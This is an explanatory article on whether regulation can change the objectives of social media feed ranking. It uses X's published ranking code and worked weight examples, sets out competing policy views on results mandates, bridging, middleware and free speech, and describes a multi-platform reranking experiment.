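# Can the law change what recommender systems optimise for?

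## How a feed is ranked and where a rule can act on it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X use recommender systems to fill the feed, the scrolling list most people see when they open the app. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the order largely determines what people see. Most large platforms order posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means behaviour the platform can log, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

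Engagement is easy to measure and good for business. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which feeds ranked by engagement retained more users than chronological ones. It also cites work that links such ranking to misinformation, political polarisation and extremist content. A Stanford-led study of X, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the platform's ranking treats outrage as interest. Findings like these have led lawmakers to ask whether regulation can make companies rank feeds for other aims. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain harms, including those that arise from the design of their recommender systems. What such a rule can change depends on how the software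 ranks posts and on which step of the ranking the rule applies to.

### Four stages

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of how a feed is ranked because it has published parts of its code since March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced how the September 2025 version assembles "For You", the default feed.

The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts using models of the user's interests and past interactions. A post missed at this stage is never scored, so a rule about scoring cannot help it.

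Next, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in each of 15 ways. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives the candidate's base score, which the system then multiplies by further factors. With the default values in the code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its score, because the system multiplies it by 0.75 for coming from such an account and by 0.75 again for being a reply.

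The software filters posts both before and after scoring, removing duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts with a safety flag. In the last stage, mixing, it places advertisements and about twenty other modules, such as suggestions of accounts to follow, among the ranked posts.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026 and has extended it since. X (2026) describes much the same outline, with posts from followed accounts and from strangers in one pool, but the new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from X's Grok model. Engineers used to define hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X dropped all of these, and the new model works from each user's history of likes, replies and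 shares. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August 2026 code, reports that the model makes about sixty predictions for every post, and that the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 after scoring and shows 35 on the screen.

### The weighted sum

The score at the centre of the pipeline is simple arithmetic:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

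The general formula is score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user takes action i and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. Each prediction is called a signal, and the sum is the ranking objective, which the system maximises when it orders posts. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while staff choose the weights and so express the company's priorities as numbers.

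*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of the 2023 release, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, which makes one reply worth 27 likes. Bekavac and Mayer cite the same ratio, from a documentation file in a companion repository, and add that a reply with which the post's author engaged counted for 150 likes. (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* has a reply worth 27 retweets. This is probably a slip, since the listed weights yield 27 only against likes.)

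By August 2026 the weights were different. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of that month's release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to the platform. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

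Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 6% and 5%. If a like and a reply count equally, A scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and B scores 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so A ranks first. Under the 2023 ratio, which counts a reply as 27 likes, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.64 and B scores 0.06 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.41, so B ranks first. B overtakes A once a reply counts for more than 1.33 likes.

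Suppose a law requires the platform to add a quality term with weight w to the score, and some agreed method rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. A then gains 0.6w on B. Without the term, A trails B by 1.41 − 0.64 = 0.77, so A regains the lead only if w exceeds 0.77 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.28.

| Weights (a like counts 1) | Post A | Post B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | A |
| Reply 10, the ratio in X's August 2026 code | 0.30 | 0.56 | B |
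| Reply 27, the ratio in Twitter's 2023 release | 0.64 | 1.41 | B |
| Reply 27, quality 1 | 1.44 | 1.61 | B |
| Reply 27, quality 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.71 | A |
| Reply 27, quality 1.5, A comes from a stranger (× 0.75) | 1.38 | 1.71 | B |

With a quality weight of 1, the company complies fully with the law, and B still ranks first. If a rule requires a quality term but doesn't specify its weight, a company can comply without changing the order.

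Writing the weight into the law would not be enough either, because only the ratios between weights affect the order. If the law fixed w at 1.5 and the company doubled every other weight, B's lead before the quality term would grow to 1.54, and the term would offset only 0.90 of it. The company could also choose a rating method that spreads posts less widely. If A were rated 0.55 and B 0.45, w would have to exceed 7.7 for A to win, even with the other weights unchanged. The company could also use the multipliers applied after the sum. In the last row of the table, A has the higher sum, but X's usual discount for posts from strangers puts B back in front.

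X's adjustments show why a single weight is hard to interpret on its own. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in a release around the end of November, and that the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to about 79. These figures deserve some caution because Mick is one user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

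### Outside the optimiser

Two processes optimise a system of this kind. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit what users did in the past. In tuning, staff adjust the weights by giving different versions of the feed to different groups of users, comparing the results and keeping the version they prefer. The weights therefore serve a further goal, such as getting people to return to the app more often, that need not appear in the formula.

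A regulator neither writes a feed's objective nor sees it run. An engineer who wants a more accurate feed can change a number, run two versions side by side and compare the results. A regulator has to describe the change in words, leave the company's staff to turn those words into numbers, and then judge from documents or samples whether the feed has changed.

The numbers may have changed by then. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and noted that Twitter kept the formula separate from the code because it adjusted the formula so often. In the same month, X's owner, Elon Musk, said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

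Even an outsider with the current weights could not work out what people will see. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan notes that their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. The effect depended on the user, the post and a feedback loop in which people react to what the feed shows them and the model learns from their reactions. An outsider would need the trained model and the data behind it to trace such effects, and Twitter could not release these without violating users' privacy. Narayanan considers the data more important than the code because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

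The August 2026 release narrowed this gap by including the code that trains and serves the ranking model, with synthetic data for experiments. In an interview that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces in part, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company could run some of the systems themselves. However, running a copy of the mechanism on synthetic data does not show what X's users actually saw.

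### Points where a rule can act

A legislator can still intervene at several points, though each leaves some decisions to the company. One is profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

| Where the rule acts | What it could require | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Data and signals | Stop using a type of data or prediction, or start using one | How much every other signal counts |
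| Weights | Keep a weight, or a ratio of weights, within limits | How to measure each signal, and every step after the sum |
| Filters | Keep a class of posts out of recommendations | How to recognise the class, and the order of the remaining posts |
| Defaults and interface | Offer a feed without profiling, or show it first | The design of the switch, and the ranking of the profiled feed |
| Measured outcomes | Reach a target, such as fewer views of false claims | The method of reaching it |
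| Disclosure and audit | Publish the objective, or open the system to inspectors | The objective itself |

One sentence of law could forbid a feed from using a signal such as viewing time. In 2023 Narayanan saw no sign that Twitter's formula counted passive behaviour such as pausing over a post, and he approved, because people pause over trashy content that they would never choose to pass on. The August 2026 configuration does count viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds weigh as much as a like predicted with certainty. Banning the signal might have little effect, however, if the posts that make people pause also make them click and reply, because the score would still include predicted clicks and replies.

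Weights are harder to regulate than the formula suggests because a single action can have more than one weight. The same walk-through describes a bonus for original posts by people who follow each other, which raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20. A legal limit on "the weight of a reply" would have to specify which replies it covers.

A law's effect on a feed can be most visible in the filters. X's published code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the statute quoted in a comment above it. The filter removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts from followed accounts differently. Election law suits a filter because a post either falls into the legal category or does not. A yes-or-no test works badly for qualities like "accurate" and "constructive", which are matters of degree.

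A rule on defaults changes which feed people get without changing the ranking. The Digital Services Act takes this approach by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling. The effect depends on how many people find that option and keep using it.

Rules on outcomes come closest to what legislators care about, and they leave engineers free to choose the method, which helps where engineers know more than the regulator. X already has some of the tools for measuring outcomes. Its code reserves a place in the feed for an occasional survey and includes a mechanism that can withhold a fixed share of posts from viewers for experiments, although the default share is zero. Changes in beliefs and moods are hard to attribute to the feed because elections and the news also affect them. To tell whether the feed caused a change, a regulator needs a comparison group, and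 the company is much better placed than anyone else to create one.

Disclosure does not by itself change how a feed's ranking signals are weighted. X presented its August release as a way for people to judge "whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), but anyone who finds it unfair still needs a way to make X change it. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, a problem Bekavac and Mayer raise in their audit of the 2025 code.

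### Accuracy, deliberation and bridging

Any rule that goes beyond disclosure needs an aim to supplement or replace engagement. Three candidates recur in the debate, and each needs a definition before anyone can measure it.

Accuracy is the extent to which the factual claims in a feed are true. Fact-checkers could rate a random sample of posts and weight each rating by the post's views, so that widely seen falsehoods count for more. Ratings of news outlets are a cheaper substitute, but using them underrates good articles in poor outlets and leaves out posts by private individuals. Many posts, such as jokes and family photographs, contain no checkable claims.

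Deliberation is an exchange in which people give reasons and respond to the reasons of others. Human coders or a language model could score conversations on whether participants support their views, respond to each other's points and remain civil. A survey could test whether users can state the other side's case. The predicted reply in X's formula is a poor proxy for deliberation. Post B in the example above may attract replies because it asks a good question or because it insults half its readers, and the formula produces the same sum in both cases.

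Bridging means favouring items that groups who usually disagree both approve of. To measure it, an analyst divides users into groups by their past ratings or behaviour and measures approval within each group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other approve of post C, while 45% of each approve of post D. Post C has the higher average approval, at 50% to 45%. If each post is instead scored by the lower of its two group figures, D ranks higher, at 45% to 10%. Community Notes, X's system of user-written context for posts, uses a more complex formula based on the same idea.

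A measure that assigns a number to each post can enter the ranking like any other signal. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed, users set how much each value should count, and the software reordered the users' own X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) of 0.06. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the value-ranked feed from the engagement-ranked one. They found it harder when they had set several values at once, which is a reason for caution about writing a long list of aims into law. X had already selected the posts in each feed, so the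 study tested a change in ranking but not in the choice of candidates.

Some measures describe people rather than posts, so they cannot go into the sum directly. The usual example is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 to 100. Every post in a feed can pass a bridging test and leave that gap unchanged if the posts that both sides like are mostly about pets and football. The aims can also conflict. A post that corrects a belief dear to one party may be accurate and start a careful exchange of arguments, but still fail a bridging test because that party dislikes it. A law that named all three aims would have to weigh them against each other and against engagement.

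## Four views on whether the law can set a feed's aim

Proposals to change a feed's aim differ in how much they would leave to the company. Some would hold companies to results and let their engineers find the method. Others would write a particular aim, such as bridging, into the rules. Advocates of user choice would let users decide instead of the company or the state. Sceptics expect outside rules to fail or think that governments should not make them. The camps overlap, as Aviv Ovadya, Luke Thorburn and Jonathan Stray, whose work supplies the case for naming an aim, also helped write the main case for results.

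### Require results and leave the method to the company

A legal duty to achieve a result leaves the method to the company's engineers, who can experiment on the feed to find one. The risk duties in the Digital Services Act work this way, in that they name harms to reduce, such as damage to civic discourse, but do not prescribe a ranking objective.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a centre for technology policy, brought together the 16 researchers and industry veterans who wrote it. They want platforms to optimise for "long-term value to users", meaning what people want from a service when they think about it, rather than what they click on impulse. By this standard, if someone watches dieting videos every night but wishes to stop, the feed should act on that wish.

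The definition deliberately leaves the method open. A platform may ask users for their preferences, survey a sample and predict how everyone else would answer, or rely on actions that take some effort, such as writing a long comment. Moehring and colleagues prefer this freedom because platforms differ. For instance, a law that confined feeds to followed accounts could not work on a service with no follow feature. They also oppose bans on personalisation, because a platform cannot serve people's considered wishes without knowing what they are.

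In their account, better feeds are rare mainly because companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. A change that makes people more satisfied over a year may reduce their daily minutes in the first weeks, when the team decides whether to keep it.

Their main remedy is a compulsory long-term holdout experiment. Each year the platform would freeze the design of the service for a representative group of users and give everyone else the year's updates. Over the following 12 months it would compare how many people in each group still used the service daily, how satisfied they were and how they fared on measures of harm. It would publish the results, which an independent auditor would check. If the updates increased clicks but drove people away, the comparison would show it without the company having to reveal what it had changed. However, the frozen feed is last year's, so if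 the company also built that feed for engagement, a slight improvement on it would look like success.

Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms disclose their ranking weights, and they anticipate some of the tricks that disclosure invites. A platform that measures predicted viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can divide the weight by 60 without moving a single post. They would therefore have companies multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal, a measure of how widely the signal varies between posts:

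adjusted weight = weight × standard deviation of the signal

Suppose viewing time has a standard deviation of 2 minutes and a weight of 0.6 per minute. Its adjusted weight is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Measured in seconds, the standard deviation is 120 and the weight is 0.01, so the adjusted weight is still 1.2. The adjustment would also expose a company that added a quality score but rated nearly all posts alike, because a signal that hardly varies has a small adjusted weight. The public would see only which quarter of the list each weight falls into, since companies might claim the exact numbers as trade secrets.

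"Long-term value" is still loosely defined. Moehring and colleagues let platforms track it partly through daily active use, which is engagement over a longer period, although they insist that platforms support any claim to serve users with evidence of what those users say they want. The term also covers what is good for the user, which may not be good for the public. For example, a person might decide, on reflection, that they enjoy a feed of flattering falsehoods about their own party. For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues would also require platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups and to make long-term value the default for everyone. Their guidance for the United States, written with the constitutional protection of speech in mind, requires that default only for minors and gives adults the option.

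Chapman (2026), associate director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* that when a regulator finds a violation, fines alone will not produce safe designs. By his figures, Meta takes in about $650 million a day, so a $1 billion fine would cost it roughly a day and a half of revenue. He would combine product changes, such as safer defaults, with better tools for users and stricter rules on how the company assesses risk. Companies would have to meet measurable targets for the tools, and independent monitors would keep checking specific outcomes after the decision. The scheme comes from the institute's *Designing Technology Remedies*, a joint report with two other organisations that draws on nearly 100 earlier remedies, including consent decrees, civil rights settlements and public health cases.

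Chapman's targets address a weakness in open-ended duties. A company that chooses both the method and the measure of success can describe its efforts and leave out their effects. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* criticises Meta's and TikTok's European risk assessments for this, because they list policies, tools and user controls but contain very little on whether any of them reduces harm.

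Drawing on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the problem lies in the law itself, because regulators have to prove a violation without first having set clear standards. She would have them issue binding design standards, including default feeds that follow preferences people have expressly stated, and make companies prove compliance with specific evidence. Regulators would then need to know which designs work, and outcome rules are attractive largely because they don't require that knowledge.

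### Name the aim

A recommender system has to maximise something, even after a rule has removed the harmful posts. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news service that is banned from showing false stories but must still choose which true ones to recommend. They conclude that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good".

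The 21 authors include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Much of the paper is about turning values into something engineers can use, and it lists values with possible indicators and design changes. For control, one indicator is whether users agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed", and one design change is to give them better controls. For well-being, a platform could use established questionnaires on life satisfaction.

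Stray and colleagues find the risk duties in the draft Digital Services Act too narrow, because they concern only harm and because companies generally reduce a system's risks after building it. A law could instead require designers to consider certain values from the start, as "privacy by design" rules do, and the paper cites a German law that obliges platforms to meet requirements for diverse content. Regulators could in principle monitor metrics, as they do for pollution, but the paper does not recommend this, because no single set of metrics would suit every recommender system, nobody has settled what level would be acceptable, and there is no agreed process for deciding which values take priority. The paper therefore supports the idea that a feed needs a stated aim more strongly than the idea that a law should state it.

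Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, wants the law to set a feed's aim. He argues that a ranking system influences what people post as well as choosing among existing posts, because it rewards the kinds of posts it favours with attention, which can bring money and power. If insults spread further than explanations, politicians and journalists learn to insult, and this affects even people who never use the app. Ovadya fears that division could pass a threshold beyond which democracy no longer functions. The evidence he cites for such tipping points comes from simulations.

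He has three demands for legislators. Any ranking requirements they write into law should include bridging. Platforms should have to measure how much they reward division and publish the results, ideally with outside audits. They should also have to "weight bridging enough to counteract any rewards for division". This last demand ties the weight to its effect, so a company could not comply by adding a token bridging term, and it would have to raise the bridging weight if it raised its others. The difficulty is then measurement, because someone has to establish how much a feed rewards division before anyone can say what would offset it.

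Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the aim as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They don't want platforms to move everyone to the political centre, or simply to show people more posts from the other side, which can harden opinions. Their most developed signal is diverse approval, which is why the post that both sides fairly liked beat the post that one side loved in the two-group example.

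Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that this signal misses a lot. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority, and posts that express it would count as bridging. Different measures of division can also move in opposite directions, as with an intervention they cite that reduced hostility between parties while increasing support for partisan violence. They recommend using many measures together and judging each against the broader goal.

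Ovadya lists some commercial reasons for a company to adopt such an aim without a law, including a better brand, less pressure from regulators, possibly more engagement in the long run and lower moderation costs. (Meta was paying a single moderation contractor more than $500 million a year.) He doubts that these will persuade managers whose pay depends on short-term figures. Ovadya and Thorburn expect large companies to adopt bridging only if it is profitable, if it costs them nothing, or if they face sustained outside pressure or regulation. They say bridging is hardest to maintain where platforms compete for attention. This is a good argument for a law, since a platform that gives up some engagement on its own may lose users to its rivals, and a rule that binds all the large platforms removes much of that risk. Platforms may also lose little by adopting bridging. Stray, Baker and colleagues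 (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, conclude from a field experiment that bridging need not conflict with a business built on engagement.

Some people who work on conflict support the approach. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance*, which grew out of 12 workshops with more than 450 civil society experts, attributes digital harms largely to platform design, which companies can change and governments can regulate. Critics object to the aim itself. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a response to an early version of Ovadya's proposal, Clyde (2022) argues that movements for social change often begin by dividing people, and that a feed that favours broad approval could bury them. Ovadya accepts that a heavy-handed version might stifle activism and calls for research into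 how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict.

Ovadya answers the charge of social engineering by arguing that every ranking is a form of it. A chronological feed favours people who post most, and ranking by engagement favours those who provoke. Since no order is neutral, he argues, somebody has to choose one, and he trusts neither companies nor sitting politicians to do it. He would give the decision to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the people affected hears from experts and interested parties before deciding. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging.

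### Give users the choice

People who distrust both companies and governments can try to avoid a common aim. The most modest approach is a right to choose a feed without profiling, over which the Dutch digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom has taken Meta to court. A more ambitious approach is to let users set the aim themselves, with controls like the value settings that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested on X.

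The most far-reaching proposal is middleware, a layer of independent ranking services between the platform and its users. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and five co-authors argued for it in *Middleware for Dominant Digital Platforms* (2021). The platform would continue to host accounts and posts, but it would have to let other organisations do the ranking. A newspaper, a church or a university could then offer its own ranking, and each user could choose one. One service might rank mainly for accuracy, another mainly for bridging, and a third purely for fun.

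Advocates of this model don't need regulators to know what a good feed looks like. The law only has to make the platform open to competing feeds, which is easier to check than whether a feed has improved civic discourse. Competition would also show which feeds people prefer, which nobody knows today. When a platform offers a single feed, heavy use of it shows only that people prefer it to leaving. The main argument, however, is that a company that ranks the news for millions of people could use that position to favour a party, as could a state that sets the feed's aim. Fukuyama and his co-authors concede that tailored feeds might split Americans further by letting groups find voices that echo their own views. In a passage that Ovadya quotes, they judge these risks to be "outweighed by the dangers of concentrated platform power".

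Ad blockers are a loose precedent. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of ad-blocking rules that others could copy and change if they disagreed with a decision. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. People will evidently install outside software to change what they see if the benefit is obvious and the effort small.

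The later history of ad blockers is less encouraging for middleware. In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, citing security and performance. The rules still allowed ad blockers but replaced the flexible interface that blockers relied on with a more restrictive one. Developers still dispute how much this weakened them. Anyone who wants the old interface now has to use another browser, such as Firefox. Gamba and colleagues conclude that whoever controls the infrastructure decides which tools users can have. A ranking service would likewise depend on the platform for candidate posts and for the data needed to make good predictions. Stray, Baker and colleagues already met this limit when they re-ranked feeds with a browser extension, which worked on desktop computers but not in the platforms' mobile apps. A middleware law would therefore have to specify in detail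 what access platforms must give, and it would have to be kept up to date. It would also have to protect privacy, because one person's feed contains other people's posts.

Another doubt is whether people will use the options a law gives them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues report that no more than a few per cent of users ever use most recommender controls. Moehring and colleagues expect defaults always to matter far more than optional settings, and they warn that offering a poor alternative can do harm. If the law guarantees only a chronological feed and people try it, dislike it and switch back, the company can say that users prefer engagement ranking. Moehring and colleagues would require at least one option that the platform has built to serve long-term value.

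Ovadya raises a different objection, which would hold even if everyone chose carefully. A user controls what she reads but has no control over what other people have reason to write. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose an angry post reaches 10 in every 100 users who have an engagement feed, and a calm post reaches 4. Among users who have a bridging feed, the angry post reaches 3 in every 100 and the calm one 8. If a share s of users picks the bridging feed, the reach per 100 users is:

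angry post: 10(1 − s) + 3s = 10 − 7s

calm post: 4(1 − s) + 8s = 4 + 4s

The calm post does better only when s exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If 30% of users choose the bridging feed, they see calmer posts, but a politician who wants attention still does better by being angry. Ovadya compares this to car safety, where buyers may choose any model because every model must meet a minimum standard. He could accept middleware if the law required every ranking service to give bridging a high weight. Such a law would bring back the common aim that middleware was meant to make unnecessary.

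### Leave the ranking alone

Sceptics of outside rules make four arguments. A person can accept one and reject the others, and answering one may not answer the rest.

A recommender's objective may be too opaque for regulators to police. Much of this objection draws on work by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, who want better feeds. A recommender system has hundreds of major components that staff continually adjust. A legal duty to disclose its "main parameters" is unclear because nobody has defined the term. Inspectors who test a feed with automated accounts learn how it treats those accounts rather than real users. Those who collect data from volunteers lack a comparison group, which the company is best placed to create. Moehring and colleagues observe that even company employees struggle to understand how their systems affect users. If that is so, a regulator could read every document and still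 not know what the feed does. The objection is weaker against rules that concern only results, provided someone independent can measure them.

The prediction that companies and creators will game any mandated measure rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its meaning once it becomes a target. YouTube, for example, once relied heavily on clicks, which by one account rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Around 2012 it moved to watch time, which according to Ovadya encouraged people to make longer videos. A company can replace a measure that creators have learned to exploit, but a legislature would have to amend the law. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that bridging is also vulnerable, both to popular pet videos and to fake accounts that simulate agreement across a divide. A company could also game a holdout experiment by neglecting the frozen feed, for example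 by failing to retrain its models, so that the current feed looked better by comparison. Moehring and colleagues would have auditors inspect both feeds for this reason.

Some sceptics doubt that ranking is the main cause of the harm. Political division has older sources, including violence, economic inequality and historical injustice, which Ovadya and Thorburn say no feed can remove. Ovadya accepts that cable news and radio may have divided Americans more than social media has. He also notes that in Kenya, India and Brazil, messaging services such as WhatsApp seem to share many of social media's problems, although they show messages in chronological order. He uses this to argue against chronological feeds, but it equally suggests that people can spread hostility without a ranking system. Stray, Baker and colleagues review several experiments, conducted with Meta's participation, that altered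 feeds and found no effect on polarisation. Ovadya replies that social media changes what television and newspapers find profitable, that small additions to division matter in a society near a breaking point, and that recommender systems may be easier to reform than cable news. The US advocacy group Public Knowledge draws a different conclusion from a similar doubt. In *Lawsuit Seeking Social Media Accountability for Buffalo Shooter Misses the Mark*, it describes algorithms as tools that can help or harm, and says lawmakers should regulate the underlying business practices and the harms.

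The free speech objection would apply even if a mandate worked perfectly. On this view, a company that ranks posts is exercising judgement about what deserves attention, as an editor does when choosing what goes on the front page. A state that orders the company to favour "constructive" posts thereby disfavours other lawful ones. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thinks words like "design" and "risk mitigation" are all too often euphemisms for rules about legally protected speech. She accepts that some laws regulate design without restricting what users say, but finds them hard to distinguish from laws that do restrict it. A ban on autoplay applies to every video alike, but a duty to reduce harm to civic discourse is harder to classify, because the company has to decide which lawful posts cause the harm and has a reason to decide as the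 regulator would wish. Ovadya shares part of this worry and compares ranking to campaign finance, where incumbents can also write rules that keep them in power.

### The questions that divide them

Each position depends on assumptions about how companies, regulators and users behave.

| Position | The company | The regulator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require results | Will serve long-term value if it has to measure and publish it | Can judge results without knowing how to build a feed | Know what they value, even when their clicks suggest otherwise |
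| Name the aim | Will not give up engagement without outside pressure | Can measure the aim once a legitimate body has chosen it | Seldom change settings, and post what the feed rewards |
| Give users the choice | Will obstruct rivals unless the law secures their access | Can enforce access without defining a good feed | Will find a feed that suits them and keep it |
| Too opaque to police | Can conceal or misdescribe what it optimises | Cannot reconstruct the objective from outside | Behave too variously for test accounts to imitate |
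| Any measure will be gamed | Will meet the wording of a rule as cheaply as it can | Cannot revise a measure as fast as others exploit it | Adapt their posts to whatever earns attention |
| Ranking is not the main cause | Has a business model that matters more than its algorithm | Would be working on the wrong problem | Bring their divisions with them |
| Ranking is protected speech | Exercises editorial judgement | Cannot promote an aim without favouring some lawful speech | Should judge for themselves what to read |

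Evidence can test many of these assumptions, and most of the dispute comes down to six questions.

- Does a new aim change anything that matters? A different ranking changes what people see almost by definition. Advocates of bridging also need it to change what people think, feel or do, and those who blame other causes predict that it will not.
- What does the change cost the platform? If a better feed loses few users, a modest push may be enough. If it loses many, companies will resist any rule that works, and a platform that complies alone will suffer for it.
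- Does the measure survive optimisation? Outcome targets and bridging scores both need a number that keeps its meaning after companies and creators have had reason to inflate it.
- Have legal duties moved any feed? The Digital Services Act has tried both open-ended risk duties and a compulsory alternative feed, so its record bears on the case for results and on the case for choice.
- Can anyone outside the company see whether it has complied? Even a middleware law would need inspectors who could tell whether rival services were getting the same posts and data as the platform's own system.
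- Who may choose the aim? Courts can say what the law allows a state to require, and surveys or trial assemblies can show whose decision people would accept. Whether that decision would be legitimate is partly a moral question, which no experiment on a feed can answer.

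## Do feeds ranked for other aims change what people think and do?

People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut the odds that participants would choose to read it by about 40%, though they rarely gave position as a reason for their choice. Position had no significant effect on how trustworthy, relevant or well made participants found the post.

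A rule that reorders posts will therefore change what people read, but a high position does not by itself make a post more convincing. If a new ranking changes opinions, it probably does so through what people read over days or months. Several teams have tested whether reranking changes opinions, using the feeds of real users in the United States. Most measured affective polarisation, usually with a feeling thermometer.

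### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of several alternative rankings on several platforms. They tested five rankers, which are programs that reorder, add or remove posts. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first posts Facebook, X or Reddit sent to their computer, usually about 50, and passed them to the team's server. The server applied a ranker and returned the altered list. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that both groups waited equally long.

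The sample consisted of 9,386 people. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and so covered the presidential election. Participants filled in a survey when they joined, and the team invited them to do so again in the week before the election and in the week before the inauguration. Each participant kept the same ranker throughout:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, shared interests or personal stories.
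- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, scaremongering, stereotypes and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that upset expectations about a party, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
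- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those two arms of the experiment. The second ranker's score was another weighted sum:

score = average of the constructive traits − ½ × average of the manipulative traits − ½ × average of the toxic traits

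Suppose post E combines a moving personal story with insults to the other party. It averages 0.6 on the constructive traits, 0.5 on the manipulative ones and 0.4 on the toxic ones. Post F is a plain question and averages 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same traits. *Uprank Bridging* uses only the constructive score, so it puts E first. The second ranker also subtracts half the manipulative score and half the toxic score. E then gets 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.15 and F gets 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.30, so F comes first. Both rankers reordered feeds heavily. On X, a post moved about 15 places on average in a list of 50.

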